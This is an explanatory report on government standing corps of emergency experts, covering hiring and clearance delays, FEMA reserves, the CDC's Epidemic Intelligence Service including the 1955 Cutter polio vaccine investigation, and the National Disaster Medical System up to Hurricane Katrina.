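# Standing Corps of Trained Experts as Emergency Response Capacity

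## What a standing corps is and why it can act faster than new hires

A standing corps is a group of full-time government experts whose job includes responding to emergencies at short notice. One example is the US Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose officers investigate epidemics. Other corps respond to nuclear accidents, cyber attacks or public failures of government computer systems. Since 2023, a few governments have also hired technical staff to test the most capable AI models. A government without a corps can call up people who hold other jobs, keep a list of volunteers, or start hiring when an emergency comes.

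Governments pay for experts in advance because emergencies unfold faster than agencies can hire. According to the Government Accountability Office, flash floods killed more than 130 people in Texas over a holiday weekend in July 2025, after a summer's worth of rain reportedly fell within hours. The average federal hire took 101.2 days in fiscal year 2023, four days more than in 2021, according to FEDmanager's *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) divides a 101-day average into 55 days from the manager's request to the accepted offer and 46 days from then until the new employee starts.

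Those averages cover every kind of federal post. An expert who will read classified material also needs a security clearance. The Top Secret process averaged 243 days in 2026 figures reported by the trade news site ClearanceJobs, including 97 days for the investigation and 126 for adjudication, the decision whether the findings permit access. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, the government's own report on vetting, shows that investigations for high-risk posts fell from 157 days to 60, but that figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and the time spent on adjudication. About 80% of workers, according to incomplete data from agencies, can start on a preliminary decision, so the 243 days cannot simply be added to the 101 days.

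Learning the job can take even longer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US federal response to disasters, gives each trainee a "task book", a checklist of courses and tasks that an evaluator signs off. FEMA's guide allows about four years to finish it, according to GAO's *FEMA Disaster Workforce* (2020).

### Four ways to have experts

FEMA uses versions of most of the available staffing arrangements at once. Its standing corps includes the Incident Management Assistance Teams, whose members generally hold four-year appointments and leave for a disaster site with little or no notice. They are usually among the first FEMA staff on the ground, where they set up the field office that later arrivals work from. In a quiet year, the government pays for their full salaries and training and gets whatever ordinary work they do in return.

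A call-up reserve consists of trained people with other jobs who become government responders when activated. FEMA's reservists must be ready to leave on 24 hours' notice throughout a 24-month appointment, except during approved leave, and FEMA can dismiss one who declines three deployments in a year without good reason. The doctors and nurses of the federal disaster medical teams serve on similar terms. A reserve costs the government little in quiet years because it pays for training and record-keeping while other employers pay the members' salaries. But FEMA officials told GAO that some reservists turned down deployments because, at the time, nothing protected their regular jobs while they were away.

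A roster is a list of vetted experts whom a government may ask for help. They may never have trained together, and they can refuse to come. American states keep rosters of health workers under the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals. GAO's *Medical Reserve Corps* covers that system and the more organised Medical Reserve Corps, whose local units reported more than 100,000 volunteers. Keeping a roster takes little more than checking licences and telephone numbers, but nobody knows beforehand how many of the people on it will agree to help.

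Surge hiring means recruiting new staff after a crisis has appeared. It costs nothing in quiet years, and it is not always slow. After hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria, FEMA sped up its hiring process and hired 4,095 local people between August and November 2017. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *VA Workforce Dashboard* gives a time to hire of 48 days as of March 2026, less than half the general average. A shortage of willing candidates may not be the bottleneck either. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, a group that brings technologists into government, said that roughly 11,000 technologists had expressed interest through her organisation. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reports that she asked administrators whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months.

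Even someone hired within two months arrives untrained, and training seems to matter more than hiring speed in the one case where their effects can be clearly separated. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, FEMA moved employees from other parts of the agency to help survivors apply for aid. They were already on the payroll, so hiring delay played no part, but they did not normally do this work. By December 2024, according to GAO, FEMA had a backlog of nearly 500,000 applications that needed more experienced staff.

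Most large responses mix the four. Reservists made up about 32% of FEMA's deployed workforce at the peak of the 2017 disaster season and about 44% in 2018. The standing teams had far fewer people, but they cover the first few days, before the larger groups arrive.

### Where the time goes

Mobilisation time is the time between a request for help and qualified people starting work on the problem. It has six steps, and preparation shortens some much more than others.

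| Step | What has to happen | What a government can do beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone tells the responders that they are needed | Keep a duty officer on call and publish the number |
| Decision | An official chooses to send them | Write down the triggers; let one person send a first team |
| Legal authority | The law lets them act, spend money and enter | Pass the statute and sign agreements in quiet years |
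| Release | Their manager or employer lets them go | Arrange cover; protect their ordinary jobs |
| Travel or system access | They reach the site or log in | Pack equipment; settle clearances and accounts |
| First useful work | They do something that people on the spot could not | Train and exercise together on the real procedures |

A standing corps can act faster than new hires only because its members are recruited, vetted and trained before a request arrives. New hires have to go through those stages as well as most of the steps needed to deploy a corps. If corps members lack clearances or have never worked together, much of the advantage disappears.

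Preparation probably saves the most time on access to classified information. Moving a person who already holds a clearance to a new organisation within the Department of War (the former Department of Defense) takes up to two days, while a new Top Secret case takes 243 on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the Performance Accountability Council measures such moves only within that department, and an AI or disease expert might have to move between departments.

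Legal authority takes longer to get during an emergency than in a quiet year. In response to the hurricanes of August and September 2017, Congress passed a law that let the US health department hire disaster medical staff without the usual competitive ranking. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020), this power took effect on 9 February 2018 and expired that November.

Release is harder to fix by planning because it depends on what people are doing and how tired they are. When FEMA asked staff who had marked themselves available to deploy, between 18% (for the California wildfires of December 2017) and 48% (for Hurricane Maria) declined. Officials attributed the refusals for Maria to harsh conditions in Puerto Rico and fatigue after two earlier hurricanes. FEMA's software sends each request to the person who has gone longest without deploying and, if that person refuses, to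 the next. At a 48% refusal rate, filling one place takes about 1.9 requests on average (1/(1 − 0.48)). A reservist has 24 hours to answer, so a run of refusals can delay filling a place by days.

### How many can go, and how many a government must recruit

The number of names on a list overstates the number of people who will turn up. The deployable share is the fraction who can actually go on a given day:

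deployable share = fraction trained × fraction of those released from other work × fraction of those fit to go

If 0.8 of the 100 people on a list are trained, 0.7 of those would be released by their managers, and 0.9 of those are fit to travel, about 50 people are available. If a government instead measured each fraction across the whole list, the formula could subtract the same people twice, such as untrained members whose managers would also not release them. The formula also shows where to spend money. Raising the release fraction from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the number available from 50 to about 65, while making everyone fit to travel would increase it only to 56.

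FEMA's records show that when Hurricane Maria made landfall, 18 of the agency's 23 cadres (groups of staff who do the same kind of disaster work) had at most a quarter of their people available. FEMA counts a responder as available only if the person is not already deployed or in training, has no leave booked in the next 30 days, and faces no administrative obstacle or restriction on assignment. The count includes people who would refuse to deploy, so a cadre with 25% available and a 48% refusal rate would send about 13 of every 100 people.

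More recent figures are lower. GAO's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) reports that 4% of the disaster workforce was available in November 2024 and 15% on 4 July 2025, the day the Texas floods began. The 4% is partly a sign of success, since it is what remained for a third disaster after FEMA had sent out 13,500 employees, the most in its history, for hurricanes Helene and Milton. Any corps that sends everyone to one emergency will have few people available for the next.

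Official records are most likely to be wrong about the fraction trained. In all 14 of the GAO focus groups that discussed the matter, participants described colleagues whom FEMA's system listed as qualified but who could not do the job. Managers of one programme at one field office said that about half of their "qualified" staff could not do their work proficiently. Some evaluators said they felt pressure to sign off tasks, because reservists get a pay rise when they qualify and managers have targets to meet. GAO warns that its focus groups do not represent the whole workforce, so the true fraction remains unknown. But if half the people recorded as trained in the example above could not do the job, the list of 100 would yield 25.

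The other formula concerns recruitment. A corps of constant size loses as many people each year as it takes in, so:

size in steady state = yearly intake × average length of service

Twenty-five recruits a year who stay four years make a corps of 100. If they start leaving after three years, the corps shrinks to 75 unless the government recruits 33 a year. Short service also lowers the trained fraction. With a year of training at the start, three quarters of a four-year corps is ready at any time, but only half of a two-year corps. FEMA's appointments look short for the training time it allows. Its guide gives people four years to complete a task book, which is as long as a full appointment on a rapid-response team and twice as long as a reservist's. Anyone who worked at that pace and did not renew would leave just as they qualified, or before.

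The same arithmetic shows how quickly departures weaken a workforce. FEMA employed about 25,134 people on average in fiscal year 2025 and lost over 4,300 of them, 55% more than the year before. Dividing the workforce by the departures gives an average stay of under six years. At the previous year's rate of departure, it would have been about nine. Local hires on 120-day terms lower both figures, so neither is a reliable estimate for career staff. Recruitment did not make up the loss, and by April 2026 FEMA reported about 20,968 employees.

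### Quiet years and people on two lists

Peacetime work, the ordinary work a corps does between emergencies, keeps its members skilled and justifies its budget. FEMA staff in every focus group described trouble completing their task books, partly because they had too few chances to deploy or to practise certain tasks. But too much peacetime work can keep members from deploying. FEMA officials said that permanent employees may be unable to deploy because of their daily responsibilities. A corps is most likely to work well when its ordinary duties resemble its emergency duties and can wait for a few weeks.

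Double counting means relying on the same person for two emergency roles. It hardly matters in a quiet year, but it can leave a reserve with no one to send when an emergency happens. For example, a nurse on a federal disaster medical team may already be treating victims at her own hospital when the team is called up. GAO notes this problem for any team member who lives in the affected state.

In Germany, where civil protection depends heavily on volunteers, Berliner, Müller and colleagues (2025) studied emergency personnel with dual roles in *Wer kommt, wenn es knallt?* (roughly, "Who comes when it all blows up?"). Interschutz's *Who comes when things go wrong?* (2025), an article from a rescue services trade fair, reports the study's finding that only about 757,140 of more than 1.7 million registered volunteers, or roughly 45%, would be ready in an emergency. About 20.5% of respondents held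 more than one volunteer post, as did 32.7% of doctors.

Second posts probably explain the smaller part of that gap. If a fifth of volunteers hold two posts each, there are about a fifth more posts than people, far short of the difference between 1.7 million and 757,140. Paid work seems to matter more. Just over half of respondents (52.2%) had full-time jobs in critical infrastructure such as energy, health or transport, where a disaster makes them busier, and 57.4% named their job as the main reason they would be unavailable. The estimate relies on volunteers' own expectations, and Germany has no binding count to check it against. Its fire service associations have asked for a national register.

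These points suggest several questions to ask about any group of emergency experts: who its members are, whether the government employs them or only has a list of their names, who can send them and under what law, how long they take to start useful work, what they do between emergencies, and what evidence shows that they helped. The last question usually has the weakest answer. GAO found that FEMA had no way to assess whether it had sent the right mix of people at the right time. Better evidence requires a comparison with places that got no help, and such comparisons exist in a few cases. MeriTalk reports that when federal technologists and health officials helped four states with Medicaid renewals, researchers estimated that automated renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points compared with other states.

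## The Epidemic Intelligence Service

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a two-year programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Its officers are doctors, scientists, nurses and veterinarians who learn epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations, by investigating outbreaks. CDC has sent them to outbreaks at short notice since 1951.

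### How Langmuir won the money

Alexander Langmuir became CDC's chief epidemiologist in 1949, when the three-year-old agency was called the Communicable Disease Center. Its founders wanted it to lend experts to any state with a disease problem, but it had almost none. Langmuir recalled in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980) that a year of intensive recruiting brought in only two young doctors, who were interested but untrained.

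Langmuir also had to compete with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, whose scientists had investigated epidemics for half a century. CDC staff asked whether NIH would answer every request from a state, and NIH officials replied, "Certainly not. Only the interesting ones." The agencies agreed that each would consult the other before sending a team in response to a request. CDC was soon answering almost all the requests, and Langmuir believed it had won the work because it was ready to take every call.

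Fear of biological warfare secured funding for the Epidemic Intelligence Service. Hamilton (2006), who directed the programme when he wrote *The Epidemic Intelligence Service*, reports that Langmuir's first attempts to fund a training scheme failed. Langmuir then argued that the country needed trained epidemiologists who could detect a secret biological attack, presumably by the Soviet bloc, and Congress funded the scheme. Langmuir's own account leaves out the failed attempts. He remembered arguing that the country had too few epidemiologists even for ordinary needs, and that a slight chance of biological warfare made the shortage worse. Langmuir and Andrews (1952) presented the new service to the public health profession in a paper titled *Biological Warfare Defense*.

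Recruits came because of the Korean War, which began in June 1950, and a draft of doctors due to take effect in July 1951. In one week of September 1950, several doctors applied to Langmuir, hoping to serve their compulsory time in epidemiology. The first class, 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer, reported to Atlanta in July 1951.

Biological attack turned out to be a small part of the work. Hamilton found that only 4–5% of investigations in both 1952–1956 and 2001–2005 involved the germs that most worry biodefence planners, while the rest concerned ordinary public health problems. A rare threat can evidently justify funding for everyday capacity when the same skills serve both, and the everyday cases then keep people in practice for the rare one. Langmuir intended this from the start, and wrote that he wanted to spread epidemiological methods for use "in war and peace".

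No budget line ever paid for training as such. All the money came through programmes against particular diseases, and the drawback was that those programmes largely determined where officers worked. When substantial funds for immunisation became available, for example, more officers went to state and local health departments.

### From application to outbreak

In the first decades, the draft brought Langmuir more applicants than he could take. He interviewed them, asked for confidential references, and then warned them that they would be on call at all times, would have little chance to practise clinical medicine for two years, and could not negotiate in advance where they would work. Many candidates chose the armed forces instead, which Langmuir regarded as useful self-selection.

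Admission is still competitive without a draft. *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026) reports that CDC chose 47 officers from 340 applicants for the class of 2025 and 40 from 274 for the class of 2026, about one in seven each time. The mix of professions has changed more. Physicians made up 85% of the officers who joined before 1981, but only 15 of the 47 in the 2025 class, which had 23 doctoral scientists.

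The fellowship opens with a course that now takes about four weeks. *A recruit enters the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Haverkos, 2016) describes a compulsory three-week course in Atlanta in July 1981. Langmuir had recruits work through practical epidemic problems in small groups. He chose officers with only a year's experience to lead the groups because he thought people learned most from a colleague slightly ahead of them. Classroom teaching takes up about 5% of the fellowship (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service*).

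Each officer has a post before the course begins. Recruits attend the annual spring conference, where serving officers present their year's investigations to a critical audience, and then state which open posts they prefer. According to Kelsey's history of the service, *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive* (2006), officers listed three choices and programme staff also weighed their strengths. Of the 95 officers in July 2025, 53 worked at CDC itself, 41 in health departments and other partner organisations, and one in a combined post. Over two years, each officer must take part in a field investigation, evaluate a system for tracking disease, analyse health data and publish findings, all under a more experienced supervisor.

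The corps's peacetime work in these posts closely resembles its emergency work. Langmuir also decided in advance that epidemic duty came before any research project, so managers could not refuse to release an officer. Any officer could expect a call more than once a year. Some state health officers who hosted EIS officers disliked the rule, but CDC rarely relaxed it.

The emergency work happens mostly through an "Epi-Aid", short for epidemiologic assistance. CDC's *Epidemiologic Assistance (Epi-Aids)* sets out the procedure:

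1. A health authority contacts a CDC specialist in the disease or the EIS office.
2. The specialist and the EIS office discuss the request, and CDC decides whether it can support it.
3. The authority sends an invitation by email.
4. The EIS office approves the Epi-Aid, and the team leaves.

According to CDC's *Requesting an Epi Aid* (2026), an Epi-Aid team must include at least one EIS officer from outside the requesting jurisdiction and generally works on site for one to three weeks. A CDC specialist supervises the team, which afterwards writes a report of its findings for the authority that invited it.

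The invitation matters legally because a public health authority "must invite" CDC before an Epi-Aid can begin. The authority keeps overall leadership of the investigation, and CDC's staff act as consultants. City and county health departments can invite CDC directly, in which case CDC makes sure that the state knows. Foreign governments and some federal officials, including those who run CDC's ship sanitation programme, can also invite it. Local officials are probably more willing to ask because they keep control. But the corps loses any days that a state spends deciding whether to ask.

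CDC has sometimes responded to requests very quickly. Langmuir remembered state health officers who were astonished to find an epidemiologist in their office the next morning, or even the same day. On 4 October 2001, Florida reported a possible case of inhaled anthrax, the first sign of the anthrax letter attacks, and a team of six EIS officers and other CDC staff flew in that day. The programme's own leaders chose to describe these successes, so they show the best mobilisation time rather than the typical one. Coronado and colleagues measured how long officers took to publish after an Epi-Aid began (a median of 828 days for journal articles), but not how long they took to leave after a request.

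### The Cutter vaccine, 1955

The United States released its first polio vaccine, made from poliovirus killed with formaldehyde, on 12 April 1955. The investigation that made the service's reputation began two weeks later. On 25 April, CDC learned of a baby in Chicago who had developed polio nine days after an injection, and an EIS officer arrived there the next morning. Another officer, posted in Napa, California, telephoned about a second case, and by 27 April CDC knew of six. All six children had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California, and the company's vaccine came off the market that day.

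On 28 April the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, set up a Poliomyelitis Surveillance Unit at CDC. Langmuir ran it with two young EIS officers, the physician Neal Nathanson and the statistician Earl Diamond, and a secretary. According to CDC's *Disease Detectives Called in to Solve Polio Scare*, Nathanson had not taken the opening course. Practically the whole corps was on full-time polio duty or on alert for it. Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall (1955) count 42 such officers in *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, while Hamilton puts the entire corps at 43.

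A committee of experts had listed three possible explanations that week, and the unit had to choose between them. The cases might be coincidence, because some children would have caught polio anyway. The injection itself might have provoked paralysis in children who were already infected, as doctors had seen with other vaccines. Or the vaccine might contain live virus. To find out which was right, the unit asked every state to report polio cases at least daily, with each patient's age, the dates of injection and first symptoms, the vaccine's maker and lot number, and the part of the body where paralysis began.

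By 1 May the Communicable Disease Center's *Poliomyelitis Surveillance Report Number 1* (1955) listed 23 polio cases after Cutter vaccine, including 15 in California and six in Idaho. It also listed three after Eli Lilly vaccine. Paralysis in the Cutter cases had started 6 to 13 days after the injection, mostly 8 to 10, and often in the injected arm. That pattern made coincidence unlikely. Then parents, brothers and sisters of vaccinated children began to fall ill. They had not been injected, so an injection could not have provoked their paralysis, and their cases pointed to live virus spreading from the vaccinated children. Laboratories later found the same type of poliovirus in connection with 100 cases.

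On 7 May, when children had received more than four million injections, the Surgeon General recommended suspending the national programme while officials reviewed safety testing. Vaccine began to reach the public again on 13 May under revised standards. By November, Langmuir and colleagues had counted 204 cases and 11 deaths linked to Cutter's vaccine. Of the cases, 79 were among vaccinated people, 105 among their families and 20 in the wider community. CDC later reported 260 cases, with 94, 126 and 40 in the same groups.

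The unit's forecasts were mixed. From the first six cases, some epidemiologists predicted 100, 200 or even 500 cases among vaccinated children, which was too high. In mid-May they predicted 100 or more among family members, which was right. The unit's judgement of the other manufacturers was less reliable. On 14 May, Langmuir, Nathanson and Diamond (1955), in *An Estimate of The Extent of the National Problem of Poliomyelitis*, treated the cases that followed other companies' vaccine as coincidental. By November, Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall strongly suspected one lot from Wyeth Laboratories, although repeated tests had found no live virus in it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a recent article, puts the Wyeth cases at 37 and criticises the confidentiality of the report on them.

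Cutter's vaccine was already off the market when the unit began work, though corps officers in Chicago and Napa had helped supply the reports that led to its withdrawal. The unit's larger contribution was evidence that the danger lay mainly with one company, which allowed the others to resume within a week. Data from the same reporting network then showed that the vaccine worked. In preliminary results from 11 states and New York City, paralytic polio was two to more than five times as common among unvaccinated children as among vaccinated children. The investigation also led the government to require fuller production records and consistent safety tests before it licensed a vaccine.

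### How big the corps is, and who stands behind it

Officers serve two years, so the steady-state size of the corps is twice its yearly intake. The corps now takes in about 47 officers a year and has 95. In the decade to 2014, CDC chose about 80 a year, which implies a corps of 160, and Hamilton counted 161 in 2003. If every class were as small as the 40 chosen for 2026, the corps would settle at 80, half its former size.

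The smaller corps has less capacity for a large emergency. Hamilton reports that 113 officers worked in the field during the 2001 anthrax investigations, more than CDC now has in total. In 2003, 102 of the 161 officers (63%) took part in CDC's response to the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). The same proportion of today's corps would be about 60 people. The share deployable on any one day during SARS was probably lower, because the 63% covers the whole outbreak.

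Routine requests would also take up more of each officer's time in a smaller corps. Coronado and colleagues counted 807 Epi-Aids between 2005 and 2014, about 81 a year, of which a fifth were abroad. They involved 1,522 deployments, or roughly one a year for each officer in a corps of 160. With 80 officers and the same number of requests, each would deploy nearly twice a year, in addition to investigating outbreaks and other problems at their own posts. CDC's 2025 update describes a sample of four Epi-Aids but gives no annual total, so it is unclear from the update whether requests have fallen along with the corps.

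Former officers greatly outnumber serving ones. CDC counts 4,175 alumni. More than a third of current state epidemiologists, the officials who direct disease investigation in each state, went through the programme, as did 44% of state public health veterinarians. Langmuir saw former officers as a reserve for a national disaster. In 1980 he counted 979 graduates, of whom 206 worked for the federal government and 61 for state or local health departments. He expected "the vast majority" of the remaining 712 to respond if called. CDC usually paid for alumni to return to the annual conference, on the grounds that it would need them in an emergency.

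The alumni network is closer to a roster than to a call-up reserve, since no contract or agreement obliges alumni to come or their employers to release them. Counting the best-placed alumni as a national reserve would also count them twice, because a state epidemiologist would be busy at home in any epidemic serious enough for a national call. Their everyday value is easier to see. They know what CDC can offer and whom to telephone, which should shorten the time before CDC is invited to help. Langmuir also noted that graduates in private practice often reported the first cases of new epidemics.

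Other countries have built similar corps, so their governments can start investigating before any American arrives. Kelsey counted 20 by 2006. India's began in 2001. *Seven years of the field epidemiology training programme (FETP) at Chennai*, an evaluation of it, explains that such programmes kept the two-year fellowship and the principle of learning through service but adapted the rest to national conditions. CDC sends resident advisers to help run many of these programmes, and more than half of the advisers between 2000 and 2016 were EIS alumni. India sent out 123 of its officers to respond to COVID-19 between March 2020 and June 2021, according to *India Field Epidemiology Training Program Response to COVID-19 Pandemic, 2020–2021*.

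### What the evaluations measured

Most of the published evidence comes from CDC's own staff and measures activity. Coronado and colleagues found that 394 of the 807 Epi-Aids led to at least one publication, and they counted how often other scientists cited the articles. They did not estimate how many illnesses the investigations prevented or how much sooner an outbreak ended. Publication is a weak substitute for those outcomes, because a team that closes a contaminated kitchen in two days may have nothing new to publish, and an outbreak that was already over can still lead to an interesting paper.

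In *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles*, Winquist and colleagues (2022) identified 353 people who had held five kinds of senior or specialist public health post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and found that 185 of them (52%) were alumni of the Service. The share ranged from a third of CDC directors to 90% of the career epidemiologists whom CDC places in state and city health departments. The study had no career histories for alumni as a group, so it could not show what fraction of all officers became leaders.

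It is also unclear how much the programme itself contributed to its graduates' careers. It selects ambitious people who already want to work in public health, and many of them might have reached the same posts by another route. Langmuir admitted that he could not know how many of the graduates in state health departments had settled on that career before they joined. CDC could learn more by comparing the later careers of applicants it narrowly rejected with those of applicants it narrowly accepted. With several hundred applicants a year and records going back decades, this would cost little.

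Measuring the effect on outbreaks is harder. States tend to ask for help with the worst ones, so a simple comparison of outbreaks with and without Epi-Aids could make the aid look useless or even harmful. It would be fairer to compare similar outbreaks in which help arrived early and late, or similar requests that CDC accepted and declined. Until someone does this, the case for the corps rests on individual investigations such as Cutter, in which readers can follow the officers' reasoning but can only guess what would have happened without them.

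COVID-19 showed the limits of the corps's size. *CDC Deployments to State, Tribal, Local, and Territorial Health Departments* records that CDC sent a team to Washington State on 21 January 2020, the day it activated its emergency centre, to investigate the first American case at the state's request. That was as quick as the responses of 1955 and 2001. But finding the first cases of a new disease takes far fewer people than tracing contacts in every county for months. Arrazola and Auer (2022), in *Assessment of Epidemiology Capacity in State Health Departments*, reported 4,136 epidemiologist posts in 2021 and a need for 2,196 more to provide basic services. A corps of 160 would have filled about 7% of that gap. State health departments had increased their epidemiology staff by 23% since 2017, mostly for COVID-19. This surge hiring added roughly 770 people, several times more than the entire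 corps could have supplied.

The response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa had followed a similar course. Coronado and colleagues found that 46 EIS officers took part in its eight Epi-Aids, and about 2,000 CDC staff and officers eventually went into the field.

### Dismissals, reversals and a smaller agency

The corps nearly lost half its members in 2025. In February, CDC's leaders warned first-year officers that they would lose their jobs in the Trump administration's dismissal of probationary workers, who are generally recent hires. CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies* reported that termination letters went out on 15 February but that the officers did not receive any. About 1,270 other probationary staff at CDC were due to be dismissed.

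That spring a federal hiring freeze threatened the next class. Recruits were matched at the annual conference before the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent department, had approved their hiring, and most needed to move before a 30 June start. Officials blamed the delay partly on the lack of a CDC director to sign off on decisions and partly on a mix-up inside the agency. The department eventually granted an exemption, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*. Without it, only the 48 officers of the 2024 class would have remained. A two-year corps is unusually vulnerable to a freeze because one missed intake halves it for two years.

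On 10 October 2025, during a government shutdown, more than 1,300 CDC employees received layoff notices, and about 700 then received emails revoking them. *Hundreds of CDC ‘disease detectives’ fired—then reinstated—in mass layoffs* (Swenson and Aleccia, 2025) reports that EIS officers were among those reinstated, citing Anne Schuchat, a former senior CDC official who was in touch with them. The headline's "hundreds" must refer to CDC staff in general, since the corps had only 95 officers. A federal health official attributed the mistaken notices to a system glitch.

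The officers kept their posts, but CDC had 26.7% fewer staff in February 2026 than in September 2024, according to *The Cost of Cutting American Science* by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that campaigns for a stronger civil service. The loss of staff affects the corps directly because an Epi-Aid needs a CDC specialist to take the call, judge whether the agency can help and supervise the team. An EIS officer one year out of the opening course cannot do that specialist's job.

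In April 2025, Milwaukee's health department was dealing with lead contamination in schools but could not reach CDC's lead poisoning experts because they had lost their jobs. During the Texas measles outbreak that year, CDC sent an Epi-Aid team, but Lubbock's public health director said that a shortage of CDC experts to consult had "definitely" affected the city's response. Lubbock also paused some of its measles work when CDC cancelled the grants that paid for it.

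The clearest case so far came in the summer of 2026, with an outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that spreads through food. The CDC laboratory that identifies parasitic outbreaks had lost 9 of its 11 staff in 2025. The Partnership links this loss, along with cuts to laboratory equipment, to the longest delay in reporting outbreak cases at CDC in 15 years. It does not separate the effect of the cuts from that of other possible causes, and it acknowledges that the costs are hard to estimate. Still, the delay is firmer evidence than officials' impressions because it is measured against 15 years of CDC's own reporting. It also affects a step that comes before any officer can be useful, since a state that does not yet know it has an outbreak will not ask for help.

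## Disaster medical teams called up from civilian jobs

The National Disaster Medical System (NDMS) is the US government's main medical call-up reserve. Its members are doctors, nurses, paramedics and other health workers, most of whom have ordinary jobs outside the federal government. When a disaster overwhelms local hospitals, they work as federal employees for up to two weeks at a time. Unlike CDC's field officers, their job is to treat patients.

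The government set up the system in 1984, according to the House Committee on Government Reform minority staff's *The Decline of the National Disaster Medical System* (2005). It was meant to help states after natural disasters and to back up military and veterans' hospitals during a war overseas. Its work changed after 1995, when it first responded to a terrorist attack, the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. By 2002 many of its missions consisted of waiting near events such as the Olympics in case of an attack.

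Most members belong to Disaster Medical Assistance Teams, which run field clinics. In December 2019, GAO counted 2,703 people on these teams, out of 3,667 in the whole system. The rest belonged to trauma, veterinary and mortuary teams and to a team that helps identify the dead. Each Disaster Medical Assistance Team is meant to have 85 members, including 21 registered nurses, 15 paramedics and 10 physicians, but only 35 people deploy at once.

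### From hospital employee to federal employee

Members apply through the federal jobs website, and the government hires them long before it needs them. They become "intermittent" employees, who work neither full time nor part time. The government pays them only for the time they deploy, according to *Disaster Medical Assistance Teams* by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that runs the system. OH-1 DMAT, an Ohio team, tells its recruits that pay follows the ordinary federal scale for each position.

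Activation solves several legal problems. A nurse licensed in Ohio could not normally practise in Louisiana on that licence alone, but every state recognises the licence of an activated member, according to ASPR's *Commitments & Legal Protection*. If a patient sues over treatment, the Justice Department certifies that the member was doing the job, and the United States replaces the member as defendant. Federal workers' compensation covers injuries. Since 2015, the government has calculated those benefits as if the member worked for HHS full time, because benefits based on two weeks' pay a year might otherwise be very small.

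Congress extended military reservists' job protection to NDMS members in 2002. *USERRA*, ASPR's guide to the law, sets out what employers must do. Employers of any size must grant leave and give the job back afterwards, and they cannot make members use their holiday for it. Members must give notice when they can. After a deployment of up to 30 days, they return to work on the next full day, once they have travelled home and had eight hours' rest.

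This removes an obstacle that FEMA officials blamed for refusals among their own reservists, but members can still lose income because employers need not make up the difference if federal pay is lower. The law also does not provide replacements to cover members' shifts, and it does not apply when a state, rather than the federal government, calls up the team.

### From a state's request to a working clinic

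A state that runs short of medical staff asks FEMA for help, and FEMA assigns the task to HHS. HHS then activates the system, and ASPR picks the teams. To save time, FEMA keeps draft orders for the requests it receives most often.

In 2002, HHS commissioned a study from the CNA Corporation, a non-profit research group, that examined, among other things, how officials chose which teams to send. *Assessing NDMS Response Team Readiness*, by Speers, Laditz and colleagues, describes a monthly rota under which three or four teams from each half of the country stood ready to go first. Officials largely ignored it. In each of the previous five years, they sent more people from teams that were off the rota than from teams on it. Teams from North Carolina and New Mexico each sent more than 40 people a year on average, while the next busiest sent 25. The researchers thought the most likely explanation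 was that these two teams had better connections with the officials who made the choices.

Favouritism of this kind weakens a reserve because people join for the chance to serve. Team leaders said a large deployment every 9 to 18 months was about right. Members lost interest if they went less often, and more frequent deployments strained employers and supplies.

Once alerted, a team had eight hours to gather its people and equipment and leave from a departure point, often a military base. Its 35 members took enough food, water, shelter and medical supplies for 72 hours, and were supposed to treat up to 250 patients a day. In 2002, 20 of 28 teams could alert members automatically by pager or telephone, and the slowest relied on personal email and telephone trees. A separate management team of 5 to more than 25 people was supposed to be in the air within two hours, a target one official called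 a "pipe dream". It dealt with other agencies and arranged fresh supplies.

The eight-hour target understates mobilisation time because it excludes the state's request, the federal decision and the journey. It was unclear whether teams could meet even that target. According to government records, no team had all the staff and equipment it was supposed to have, but when Speers and colleagues interviewed the teams, 16 of the 28 appeared fully ready on both counts. The results differed partly because the official inventory left out equipment that teams had bought themselves or received as gifts. The government sent more tents to one team that already had donated ones, while the team's real shortages continued.

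The teams' deployment record supports the estimate that about half of them were ready, even though the teams had an interest in sounding ready. Only 15 of the 29 operational teams had taken part in a deployment of 30 or more people since 1997. The House committee's minority staff later wrote that officials had claimed 70 ready medical teams, which exaggerates the gap between claimed and actual readiness. The testimony that Speers and colleagues cite gives a total of about 70 teams of every kind, including mortuary teams, and only 27 medical teams able to leave within hours.

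### Hurricane Katrina, 2005

In 2003, Congress moved the National Disaster Medical System from HHS to the new Department of Homeland Security, where it became a section of FEMA. HHS no longer controlled the teams but, as the Congressional Research Service's *2005 Gulf Coast Hurricanes* notes, still had the job of coordinating the medical response to disasters. The system's budget stayed at $34 million a year, of which $20 million went to other purposes. By 2005 the system had a third of its former staff.

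In January 2005, Jeffrey Lowell, the Homeland Security secretary's medical adviser, warned in a report that the system could no longer meet the demands on it and recommended $217 million in new funding. One team leader had put $11,000 of expenses on a personal credit card and could not get the money back. Lowell resigned the following month, and the department had no chief medical officer until after Katrina.

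Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August. The next day FEMA activated a team from Oregon, whose written account gives the clearest timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 August | FEMA activates the team |
| 31 August | 33 people leave; two stay behind with the equipment, which FEMA will not send by air |
| 1 September | The team reaches New Orleans airport |
| About five days late | The team's own equipment arrives |
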